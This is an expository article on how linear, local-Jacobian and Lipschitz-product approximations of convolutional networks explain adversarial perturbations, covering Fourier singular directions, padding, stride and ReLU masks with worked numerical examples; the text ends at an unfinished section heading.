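# Linear approximations of convolutional networks in adversarial analysis, and how ReLU, biases and batch normalisation limit them

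## What it means to treat a convolutional network as a linear system

A convolutional network is a neural network, most often used for images, whose layers apply the same small pattern of weights at every position of their input. These networks classify photographs well, but a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can make them output a different class. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) define x′ as an adversarial example to x with perturbation δ if the two are no more than δ apart, a person would put them in the same class, and the classifier gets x right and x′ wrong.

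Much of the mathematics of adversarial perturbations treats the network, or some part of it, as a linear system, that is, as multiplication by a matrix. Linear algebra then gives the input directions that the matrix stretches most, which are the natural candidates for an attack. Real networks also contain rectified linear units, biases and normalisation layers, which a plain matrix multiplication leaves out. The usefulness of the analysis depends on how much these change the network's behaviour.

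### The parts of a layer

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, which we can treat as a single vector x. A convolution computes weighted sums of neighbouring entries. With a 3-by-3 kernel on a grey image, each output is a weighted sum of nine adjacent pixels, and the same nine weights are used at every position. Since every output is a weighted sum of inputs, the convolution is equivalent to multiplying the input vector by a matrix. Most of the matrix's entries are zero, and its rows are shifted copies of one another. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore describe a convolutional layer without its activation function as a linear operator.

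The layer then adds a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum. The bias does not depend on the image. Next, the layer applies an activation function to each entry separately. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks place batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. It rescales and shifts each channel of the convolution's output using a mean and a variance for that channel. A classifier stacks many such layers, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

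### Linear, affine and piecewise affine functions

A function f is linear if f(sx + ty) = s f(x) + t f(y) for all inputs x and y and all numbers s and t. Every such function on vectors is multiplication by a matrix, f(x) = Wx. An affine function adds a constant vector, f(x) = Wx + b, so a convolution with a bias is affine. People often call both "linear", which matters little for perturbations because the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another: f(x + δ) − f(x) = Wδ.

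A piecewise affine function divides the input space into regions and is affine on each, with a matrix and a constant that can differ between regions. ReLU is the simplest case, with slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it. Chains of affine maps and ReLUs are also piecewise affine, and so is a whole ReLU network, provided its normalisation layers use fixed means and variances. In *AdjointBackMapV2*, Wan and Choe (2021) object to theories that treat a convolutional layer as a linear time-invariant system, the signal-processing term for a linear map that treats all positions alike, because the bias and the activation function both violate that assumption.

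The singular value decomposition fully describes how sensitive a single matrix's output is to changes in its input. It gives a set of perpendicular input directions v1, v2, … of length one, called the singular directions, and a matching set of perpendicular output directions. A perturbation of length t along vi changes the output by length σit along the matching output direction. The numbers σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … are the singular values. Each is a gain, meaning the length of the output change divided by the length of the input change that caused it. For example, the matrix [[3, 0], [0, 0.5]] triples any change along the first axis and halves any change along the second. The mixed change (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, becomes (1.8, 0.4), of length about 1.84. No direction has a gain above σ1 = 3. If a network were a matrix, an attacker who wanted the largest output change for a given length of perturbation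 would only need to know v1.

### Three practices under one name

Papers on adversarial examples use "linear" for three different calculations, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The global linear model comes from deleting every activation function and multiplying the layers' matrices together. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) treats stacked convolutions "without activation functions" as one matrix and shows that its singular directions are Fourier waves. Tsuzuku and Sato concede that the approximation may fail for deep non-linear networks, but still expect these directions to disturb the hidden layers. The model describes what the weights alone would do to a perturbation. Its matrix is the same for every image, and so are the singular directions, which makes the model attractive to anyone looking for a universal perturbation,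 a single fixed change that alters the predictions on a large share of images.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the procedure. Let the first layer have the matrix W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and the second W2 = [1, −1], with a ReLU between them and no biases or normalisation. Written out, the network is

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

Without the ReLUs, the network becomes (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2. The matrix product W2W1 = [1·1 + (−1)·1, 1·1 + (−1)·(−1)] = [0, 2] gives the same result. This matrix has one non-zero singular value, 2, and its singular direction is the x2 axis. The global linear model thus predicts that, at every input, raising x2 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2 and changing x1 has no effect. A perturbation of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, should shift the output by 0.8, a gain of 1.6.

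The local linear model keeps the activation functions but describes the network only near one image. Its matrix is the Jacobian J(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j at the image x. For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ, with an error that shrinks faster than δ. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact as long as x and x + δ lie in the same linear region, one of the pieces on which the network is affine. Researchers use the local model to construct adversarial examples, attribute predictions to pixels, and detect images unlike the training data (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026, *How Local Is Local Enough?*).

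Daniely and Mehalel write the Jacobian of a network with t convolutional layers as J = DtΛt ⋯ D1Λ1, where each Λ is the matrix of a convolution and each D holds the slopes of the activation functions at the current image. Only the D factors depend on the image, and replacing them all with the identity matrix turns the local model into the global linear model.

Both kinds of work use singular vectors, so their presence in a paper does not show which model it uses. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge (2019) linearised the components of trained residual networks, in which each block adds its input back to its output, and followed small perturbations along the singular vectors. This is a local analysis, though Rothauge found that the singular values differed only slightly from image to image. The method in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* falls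 between the two, because Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) computed a generalised kind of singular vector for the hidden layers of trained networks from one batch of 64 images, then used the result to perturb 50,000 others.

The product bound limits how much the network can amplify any perturbation of any image, but it does not identify a direction. The smallest such limit is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest gain between any two inputs, which is hard to compute exactly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the standard substitute, which is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. This works because the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. A convolution's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, and the bias does not affect it. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, since max(0, z)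 never moves two numbers further apart. Multiplying the layers' largest singular values therefore gives an upper limit for the whole network. For a residual block, the factor is at most 1 plus the constant of the part that the shortcut skips.

This is the only one of the three calculations that can rule attacks out. Petersen and Zech prove that if a two-class network has Lipschitz constant C and a score of size s for the correct class at some image, then no adversarial example lies closer than s/C. The guarantee is often too weak to use. Ten layers with a largest singular value of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, so with a score of 5 the safe distance is about 0.005. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by just one of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file moves the image a distance of about 1.5. The network reaches the bound only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out exactly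 along the direction the next layer stretches most, and the activations leave it intact. Szegedy and colleagues noted in their original paper that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples appear, but large bounds do not show that any exist.

The gain of the other two models cannot exceed the product bound. At a given image, the Jacobian may have a larger or smaller top singular value than the global matrix.

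### The linear hypothesis

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse, that networks are too linear. Their argument starts from a single weighted sum. If w is a weight vector and η a perturbation, then

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose the attacker may change each input coordinate by at most ε. The attacker increases w·η most by giving each coordinate of η the size ε and the sign of the matching weight. With w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and ε = 0.1, this gives η = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and w·η = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. For n weights of average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, which grows in proportion to n with ε and m fixed.

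The effect is large for images of realistic size. Let m = 0.01 and let ε be one gray level, 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 28 by 28 grayscale image has n = 784, and the shift is 0.03. A 224 by 224 colour image has n = 150,528, and the shift is 5.9. If the score w·x was 3, the attacker can push it to −2.9 by changing each value by one gray level, the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. For weights of similar magnitude, the typical shift is then about εm√n, which is 0.015 for the colour image, nearly four hundred times smaller.

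However, high dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile. The attack has to change the sign of the score w·x, so it succeeds once ε exceeds |w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Petersen and Zech show that this ratio is very likely to be small for a random weight vector in high dimension and an image of moderate length. The ratio need not be small for a trained classifier whose scores grow in proportion to n. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports a similar objection from Tanay and Griffin, who built linear models that are not sensitive to adversarial examples and concluded that linear behaviour is not a sufficient explanation.

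To carry the argument over to deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose ReLUs and similar units precisely because they behave in nearly linear ways and are easy to train. A cheap attack on a linear model should then work on a deep network too. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces the weight vector with the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the image:

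η = ε · sign(∇x L(x, y)),

where y is the correct class. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradient. For logistic regression, whose score is a single weighted sum, the method finds the worst perturbation exactly. For a deep network it is an application of the local linear model, since the gradient belongs to the image at hand.

Early attack results made the hypothesis persuasive. On MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, perturbations with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several affine functions. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1. Training on adversarial examples lowered the MNIST maxout network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. This improvement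 complicates the hypothesis, because the retrained network was still built from the same piecewise affine parts.

The method's success also does not show that the network is linear, because the loss only has to keep rising along the chosen direction until the class changes, and a curved function can do that too. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the class scores of a maxout network along the attack direction for one image and found them "conspicuously piecewise linear". But a maxout network is piecewise affine by construction, so the important question is how long the pieces are. Petersen and Zech give a sufficient condition for a two-class ReLU network. Suppose the linear region around x and the true class of x both extend further than the score divided by the length of its gradient. Then a step of just over that distance along the gradient, in the direction that lowers the correct class's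 score, produces an adversarial example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested directly whether images and their fast-gradient-sign versions lay in the same linear region, and found that they did not.

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", though they argued against it. By 2020 the survey found no explanation that the whole field accepted. Theorists have since proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), which restates the hypothesis as approximate linearity ("better, affine") over large regions, proves that a gradient step finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks. Daniely and Mehalel extended the result to convolutional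 networks. They proved that, with high probability, a single gradient step changes the class, and that for typical inputs the step's length is of the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For d = 150,528 that is about a quarter of one per cent of the input's length, up to a constant. Their proof relies mainly on the network being approximately linear near the input, in the sense that the gradient changes by only a fraction of its length over the whole step. The theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, and it does not cover trained weights.

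Tsuzuku and Sato took the hypothesis further than any of these proofs. They divided it into three claims: modern networks behave like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations align with the weight vectors, and different networks learn similar functions. Together these would explain why one perturbation can fool a network on many images, and fool many networks. Gradients computed separately for each image cannot explain this, because they may point in different directions. A shared direction requires the global linear model, or something close to it, to hold across images.

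## The argument from convolution to sensitive Fourier directions

Tsuzuku and Sato gave the most complete argument that convolutional networks have such shared directions, and they identified the directions as Fourier waves. A Fourier wave on an image is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls like a cosine, with one spacing and one orientation. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

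1. Without its bias and activation function, a convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix.
2. If the layer wraps the image around at its edges, so that the right-hand neighbour of a row's last pixel is the row's first pixel, the matrix turns each Fourier wave into a multiple of the same wave.
3. Stacks of such layers keep this property, with or without skip connections and normalisation.
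4. The network without its activation functions is a good enough approximation of the real one.
5. Therefore, the input directions to which the network is most sensitive are single Fourier waves.

The list of waves does not depend on the network's weights; training only determines which waves get the largest gains. An attacker who accepts the argument can therefore search over two whole numbers, the wave's vertical and horizontal frequency, instead of 150,528 pixel values. The first three premises follow from linear algebra, given assumptions about padding and stride that real architectures only partly meet. The case for ignoring the activation functions rests on the linear hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues.

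### The singular values of one convolution

The effect of wrap-around padding is easiest to see in one dimension. Take four pixels arranged in a circle and the filter (−1, 2, −1), which doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. The layer's matrix has the rows (2, −1, 0, −1), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (−1, 0, −1, 2). Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, and the entry that drops off the end returns at the start. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. It does the following to the four waves that fit on the circle:

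| Wave | Input | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| One cycle, cosine | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 2 |
| One cycle, sine | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 2, 0, −2) | 2 |
| Two cycles | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (4, −4, 4, −4) | 4 |

The inputs are perpendicular to one another, and so are the non-zero outputs. The four waves are therefore a complete set of singular directions, with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 0.

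The same thing happens with any filter and any number of pixels n. Let ω = exp(2πi/n), and write the wave with u cycles as the complex numbers ω^(uj) for the positions j = 0, …, n − 1, which hold the cosine and the sine together. If the filter has weight K_p for the neighbour p places away, the output at position j is

Σ_p K_p ω^(u(j+p)) = ω^(uj) · Σ_p K_p ω^(up).

The sum on the right does not depend on j, so the convolution multiplies the wave by a single number, whose absolute value is the wave's gain. For the filter (−1, 2, −1), this number is 2 − 2cos(2πu/n). When n = 4, it equals 0, 2, 4 and 2 for u = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

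Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, worked this out for images. For an n-by-n image with one channel, the layer's n²-by-n² matrix splits into n-by-n blocks, one for each pair of image rows. Every block is circulant, and the blocks themselves follow a circulant pattern, so the matrix is "doubly block circulant". Its singular directions are the two-dimensional waves ω^(ui+vj), and the gain of each is

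|Σ_p Σ_q K_pq ω^(up+vq)|,

the absolute value of the filter's two-dimensional Fourier transform at the frequency (u, v).

A real layer has several channels, with a separate filter from each input channel to each output channel. At a given frequency, each filter multiplies the wave by its own number. For m input and m output channels, these numbers form an m-by-m matrix P(u,v), which mixes the channels but does not change the frequency. Sedghi and colleagues proved that the layer's singular values are those of all n² matrices, one for each frequency, taken together. With several channels, a singular direction is a wave combined with channel weights that set how strong the wave is in each channel and how far it is shifted.

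Suppose a one-dimensional layer applies (−1, 2, −1) to one channel and (1, 2, 1) to another and adds the results. On four pixels, its mixing matrices are [0, 4] for the constant wave, [2, 2] for one cycle and [4, 0] for two cycles. Their singular values are 4, 2.83 and 4. The corresponding directions put the constant wave entirely in the second channel, the one-cycle wave equally in both, and the two-cycle wave entirely in the first. The attack that Tsuzuku and Sato derive from their argument adds the same wave to all three colour channels rather than choosing a weight for each.

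The result also makes the computation much faster, which helps explain why so many analyses assume wrap-around padding. In *LFA applied to CNNs*, van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) needed over 400 seconds to decompose a matrix with 16,384 rows directly. With the Fourier method of Sedghi and colleagues, they computed the 1,048,576 singular values of a larger layer in 2.5 seconds.

Sedghi and colleagues applied the method to a trained residual network. The layers closest to the input had the largest singular values, and most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more, so the top direction is one of many that these layers do not shrink. Small filters also give similar gains to neighbouring frequencies. For the filter (−1, 2, −1) on 224 pixels, the gain changes by at most 0.06 from one frequency to the next. Tsuzuku and Sato trained single 3-by-3 layers to respond as strongly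 as possible to one wave and found that they also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. A mixture of neighbouring waves, such as a ripple confined to one part of the image, can therefore have almost the same gain as the best single wave.

### Limits on the possible singular values

A convolution with a small filter has few weights and a great many singular values, so the singular values cannot vary independently. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, derived a formula for wrap-around layers with one input or one output channel. For a single filter (f0, f1, …) in one dimension, the square of the singular value at frequency j is

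c0 + 2 Σ_i c_i cos(2πij/n),

where c0 is the sum of the squared weights and c_i is the sum of the products of weights i places apart. For (−1, 2, −1), c0 = 6, c1 = −4 and c2 = 1. At two cycles on four pixels, this gives 6 + 8 + 2 = 16, whose square root is the gain of 4 in the table.

The cosine is the same for j and n − j, so at most two singular values lack an equal partner. In the four-pixel example, the unpaired values are 0 and 4. The pairing means that shifting a wave sideways does not change its gain. Where singular values are equal, any mixture of their directions is also a singular direction, which is why Tsuzuku and Sato state that the singular directions can be chosen to be Fourier waves. Images contain only real numbers, so their attack combines each complex wave with the one at the opposite frequency.

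Because of this constraint, a designer cannot remove one sensitive wave from a layer without changing the others, which matters for defences that lower a layer's largest singular values. Sedghi and colleagues lowered every singular value above a limit to that limit, which generally produces a filter as large as the image. They then deleted the weights outside the original small window, which changes the singular values again. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind cannot be correct, because there may be no small filter with the requested singular values. Sedghi and colleagues nevertheless found that the result was often close to the limit.

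### Stacks of layers and skip connections

Tsuzuku and Sato's Proposition 1 restates the result for one layer as a factorisation:

M = (I ⊗ Q) L (I ⊗ Q)ᴴ.

Here M is the layer's matrix, the columns of Q are the two-dimensional waves, and I ⊗ Q applies Q to each channel separately. The superscript H marks the conjugate transpose, which undoes Q. Read from right to left, the formula converts each channel into frequencies, uses L to mix the channels at each frequency, and converts the result back into pixels.

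Proposition 2 covers a stack of layers with stride 1 and no activation functions. One layer's conversion back into pixels cancels the next layer's conversion into frequencies, as the proof in the *Appendix of On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* shows. Only the product of the L matrices remains in the middle. At each frequency, the whole stack therefore acts as the product of the layers' small mixing matrices, and its singular directions can again take the form

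a ⊗ f_i ⊗ f_j,

where a holds the channel weights and f_i and f_j are one-dimensional waves along the two sides of the image.

The wave that a stack amplifies most can differ from the waves that its individual layers amplify most. Suppose a stack applies the filter (−1, 2, −1) to four pixels in a circle and then applies (1, 2, 1). For waves with zero, one and two cycles, the first filter has gains of 0, 2 and 4, and the second has gains of 4, 2 and 0. The stack's gains are the products 0, 4 and 0, so it is most sensitive to waves with one cycle, although each layer amplifies a different wave twice as much. The product bound for this stack is 16, four times the largest gain that any perturbation reaches.

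Proposition 3 adds a skip connection, which changes the matrix from M to M + I. The identity matrix leaves every wave unchanged, so the singular directions can still be single waves, but the gains depend on the signs of the multipliers. Adding a skip connection to the filter (−1, 2, −1) changes the multipliers 0, 2 and 4 to 1, 3 and 5. The filter (1, −2, 1) has the same singular values before the change, but its multipliers 0, −2 and −4 become 1, −1 and −3. Proposition 4 extends the result to normalisation layers at test time, which merge into the convolution.

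### Zero padding

Most image networks pad with zeros instead of wrapping around. Zeros then replace the wrapped entries in the layer's matrix, making it a Toeplitz matrix, which has the same number along each diagonal. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that Fourier waves no longer diagonalise this matrix. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) models convolutions with Toeplitz matrices because they are "more faithful to practical convolutional architectures".

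In the four-pixel example, zero padding lowers the largest singular value from 4 to 3.62. The matching direction is (0.37, −0.60, 0.60, −0.37), an alternating pattern that fades towards the edges. On a row of 224 pixels, the largest singular value is 3.9998, practically the same as with wrap-around. The direction still fades towards the edges and makes an angle of about 25 degrees with the pure alternating wave. The claim that the most sensitive direction is a single Fourier wave is therefore strictly false for this layer, but this hardly matters to an attacker, because the pure wave has a gain of 3.992.

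Several results confirm that the singular values themselves converge as inputs grow. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) proves that the average difference between the zero-padded and wrapped singular values shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n-by-n inputs. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses a classical theorem to show that the largest singular value of a zero-padded layer approaches the maximum of the filter's Fourier transform when the image is much larger than the filter. Van Betteray and colleagues compared full sets of singular values for layers with 16 channels on 4-by-4, 8-by-8 and 32-by-32 inputs. The two kinds of padding gave clearly different values on small inputs, and the difference disappeared as the inputs grew.

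The approximation is thus weakest deep inside a network, where the feature maps are small. Border pixels make up 1.8% of a 224-by-224 image but 49% of a 7-by-7 map, the size of the last maps in many ImageNet classifiers. Depth also weakens the approximation because each 3-by-3 layer spreads the effect of the padding one pixel further inward. After 20 such layers on a 56-by-56 map, only the central 16-by-16 square is unaffected.

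Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured the error in the largest singular value for random filters, averaging over 100 trials per setting. The error grew with the number of channels and the filter size, and they judged that it could be large. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the same experiment in nearly the same words, so it is not independent confirmation. The measurements are absolute differences, and the largest singular value of a random layer also rises with the number of channels, so the relative error may have grown more slowly or not at all.

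For safety guarantees, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Wrap-around on the same number of pixels can give too low a value. On five pixels, the filter (−1, 2, −1) has a largest singular value of 3.62 with wrap-around and 3.73 with zero padding. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, therefore proved a correction. Their method bounds the wrapped layer's largest singular value from above by repeatedly squaring the channel-mixing matrices. Multiplying the bound by

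(1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), with α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/n,

makes it valid for zero padding, where k is the filter's width and t sets the number of squarings. For a 3-by-3 filter on a 224-by-224 input with t = 5, the factor is 1.005. On a 7-by-7 map, the theorem allows t to be at most 2, and the factor is then 1.24.

Another safe method is to pad the image with zeros, then wrap the padded image around at its edges. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) does this in networks whose layers must never lengthen a perturbation, and removes the extra border afterwards. The guarantee still holds because adding zeros doesn't change a perturbation's length and removing pixels cannot lengthen it.

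### Stride and average pooling

A layer with stride s computes its output only at every s-th position in each direction. Some different waves have the same values at these positions, an effect called aliasing. With four pixels and stride 2, only positions 0 and 2 remain, so the constant wave (1, 1, 1, 1) and the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) both become (1, 1).

By Proposition 5, if the stride s divides the image width N, each singular direction can be a combination of waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s. In two dimensions, that means up to s² waves. For example, a layer that copies every second of four pixels has a gain of 1 for the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), which is an equal mixture of the constant and alternating waves. Either wave alone has a gain of only 0.71. In general, the best single wave for one layer with stride s on a two-dimensional image reaches at least 1/s of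 the largest gain, or at least half of it for stride 2.

*Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) extends the formula of Sedghi and colleagues to this case. The mixing matrices of each set of s² aliased frequencies merge into one wider matrix, which leaves (N/s)² matrices instead of N². *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the coupling for one-dimensional filters by writing the product AᵀA, where A is the layer's matrix, in terms of frequencies. This product is diagonal at stride 1, but at stride d it gains extra diagonals that link frequencies N/d apart. The paper proposes two training objectives that suppress these links, so that the layer preserves the length of its input more closely.

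Tsuzuku and Sato describe the sensitive directions of a strided layer as combinations of "a few" Fourier waves. This description fits one layer with stride 2, which combines at most four, but a whole network can combine many more. Without activation functions, a stack of strided convolutions equals a single convolution with a larger filter, whose stride is the product of the individual strides. A residual network that reduces a 224-by-224 image to a 7-by-7 map has a total stride of 32, so each of its singular directions can combine up to 1,024 waves.

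Average pooling, which replaces each window of pixels with its mean, is a convolution with equal weights, so Proposition 5 also covers it. Many classifiers use it at the end to reduce each channel to its mean over the whole map. In a linear stack with stride 1 and wrap-around padding, every wave except the constant one averages to zero, so the global linear model predicts that no striped pattern changes the class scores. With a total stride of 32, waves whose two frequencies are both multiples of 7 become constant on the 7-by-7 map, so averaging does not remove them. These are one in 49 of all waves, and the linear model predicts that the others have no effect. Tsuzuku and Sato observed, however, that trained networks have similar sensitivity to neighbouring frequencies. The linear argument is therefore more plausible for the hidden layers than for the final scores.

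### Max-pooling and activation functions

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, which no matrix can do. If a window contains 1 and 0.9, raising the second value by 0.2 raises the output by 0.1, but lowering it by 0.2 changes nothing. Tsuzuku and Sato leave max-pooling out of their propositions and note that it mixes Fourier waves. They suggest that this is why LeNet and DenseNet resisted the Fourier attack better than their other architectures. The explanation is doubtful, since the standard VGG architecture also contains max-pooling and was the easiest of the four to fool on the CIFAR-100 images.

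The activation functions are a greater difficulty because they follow almost every convolution. A ReLU turns the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the sum of a constant wave and an alternating wave, each with amplitude 1/2. The next layer therefore receives two frequencies, but the linear argument applies only to one, and the constant part does not average to zero. None of the five propositions covers this step.

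Because of this gap, Tsuzuku and Sato caution that the linear approximation may not hold well in deep networks. Their propositions identify the most sensitive directions only for linear networks, and they rely on experiments for real networks.

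## ReLU as a mask that depends on the input

Applying a ReLU to a number amounts to multiplying it by 1 or 0. For a layer with matrix A and no bias, this gives an exact formula:

ReLU(Ax) = D(x)Ax.

The output of a ReLU layer without a bias is D(x)Ax, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive entry of Ax and a 0 for every other entry. The diagonal of D(x) is the layer's activation mask. If Ax = (3, −1, 2), the mask is (1, 0, 1) and the output is (3, 0, 2). The layer is non-linear only because the mask changes with x. Adding a bias b changes the output to D(x)(Ax + b) and shifts the threshold at which each unit switches on.

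Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*, write the layer as D(x)UΣVᵀx, where D(x) is the mask and A = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix. U contains the output directions, Σ the singular values and V the input directions. The mask acts after the matrix has scaled the input along its singular directions. A unit's output usually combines small contributions from many of these directions, so switching the unit off weakens several of them at once.

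A perturbation δ changes the layer's output by D(x)Aδ as long as no unit switches on or off. Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Singular Value Perturbation and Deep Network Optimization*, multiply the masks through a stack of p layers. On each linear region, the stack multiplies its input by

J = DpWp ⋯ D1W1

and adds a constant that collects the biases. This is the Jacobian that Daniely and Mehalel use, but with ReLU the slopes in the D matrices can only be 0 or 1. A network with N units therefore has at most 2^N different Jacobians, one for each mask. A skip connection around a layer changes its factor from DW to DW + I, so a perturbation that the mask blocks still travels along the shortcut.

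### The four Jacobians of a small network

The example network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) has two ReLU units, and all four possible masks occur. At the input (1, 2), the first layer produces (3, −1), so the mask is (1, 0). The Jacobian is then

[1, −1] · [[1, 0], [0, 0]] · [[1, 1], [1, −1]] = [1, 1].

The table below shows the same calculation at one point in each region. The last column is the change in the output when the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4). The global linear model predicts a change of 0.8 at every point.

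| Input | Mask | Jacobian | Largest gain | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.7 |
| (1, −2) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.1 |
| (−2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The global linear model is correct only in the first region, where both units are on. At (−2, 1) the mask turns both units off, so small changes to the input have no effect on the output, even changes in x2, to which the global model is most sensitive.

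At (1, 2), the mask also makes the output sensitive to x1. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output from 3 to 3.1, although the global model predicts no change. In the global model, x1 contributes to the output with weight 1 through the first unit and weight −1 through the second, so the two contributions cancel. At (1, 2) the second unit is off, so only the first unit's contribution remains.

The global linear model can underestimate a network's sensitivity as well as overestimate it, because terms can cancel once the ReLUs are deleted. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so its gain is 1 at every input except zero. Deleting the ReLUs leaves x − x = 0, so the model predicts that no perturbation has any effect.

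For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the global model exactly predicts the difference between the outputs at x and −x. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, f(x) − f(−x) always equals W2W1x. In the example network, f(1, 2) = 3 and f(−1, −2) = −1, and the global model predicts their difference of 4. The Jacobians at x and −x also average to half the global matrix. But an attacker compares an image with a slightly altered copy, not with its negative, and the copy usually has nearly the same mask as the original. With more hidden layers, the identity does not hold in general.

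### How a mask changes a layer's singular values

Switching off a unit replaces one row of the layer's matrix with zeros. Riedi and colleagues prove that this never raises any singular value: the largest singular value of DA is at most the largest of A, the second at most the second, and so on. If m units are off, the classical interlacing theorem also limits the loss:

σi(A) ≥ σi(DA) ≥ σi+m(A).

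The sum of the squared singular values falls by the sum of the squared weights in the deleted rows. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of zero, Riedi and colleagues claim the upper limit only for the largest singular value. The standard inequality σi(DA) ≤ σ1(D)σi(A) extends the limit to every singular value.

A convolution on four pixels shows what happens to the directions. With wrap-around padding, the filter (−1, 2, −1) has singular values 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) is its most sensitive direction. Let the image be (1, 1, 0, 0), a bright patch next to a dark one. The convolution produces (1, 1, −1, −1), so the ReLU switches off the last two units. The matrix that acts on small perturbations of this image is

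DA = [[2, −1, 0, −1], [−1, 2, −1, 0], [0, 0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0, 0]].

Its singular values are 3.16, 1.41, 0 and 0. Their squares sum to 12, half of the original 24, because the squared weights in each of the two deleted rows summed to 6.

The most sensitive direction is now proportional to (3, −3, 1, −1), which is largest on the two pixels whose units are on. It is the sum of twice the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) and the one-cycle wave (1, −1, −1, 1). If the bright patch moves to the other two pixels, the direction becomes (1, −1, 3, −3), at an angle of 53 degrees to the first. A single Fourier wave is therefore no longer the best perturbation of either image, but the alternating wave still has a gain of 2.83 on both, about 11% below the maximum.

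The absolute value is a useful comparison because it is as non-linear as ReLU but deletes nothing. Its D matrix contains 1 and −1, and Riedi and colleagues show that multiplying by it leaves all singular values unchanged. A single layer also keeps its input directions, because flipping the signs of some outputs doesn't change the length of the output. In a stack of layers, the flipped signs matter because the next layer combines the outputs.

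These results hold for one layer at a time. In the absolute value network, the mask lowers the first layer's largest singular value from 1.41 to 1, but the gain of the whole network rises from 0 in the global model to 1. The product bound remains valid because it multiplies the layers' largest singular values and does not rely on cancellation between layers.

### How ReLU mixes frequencies

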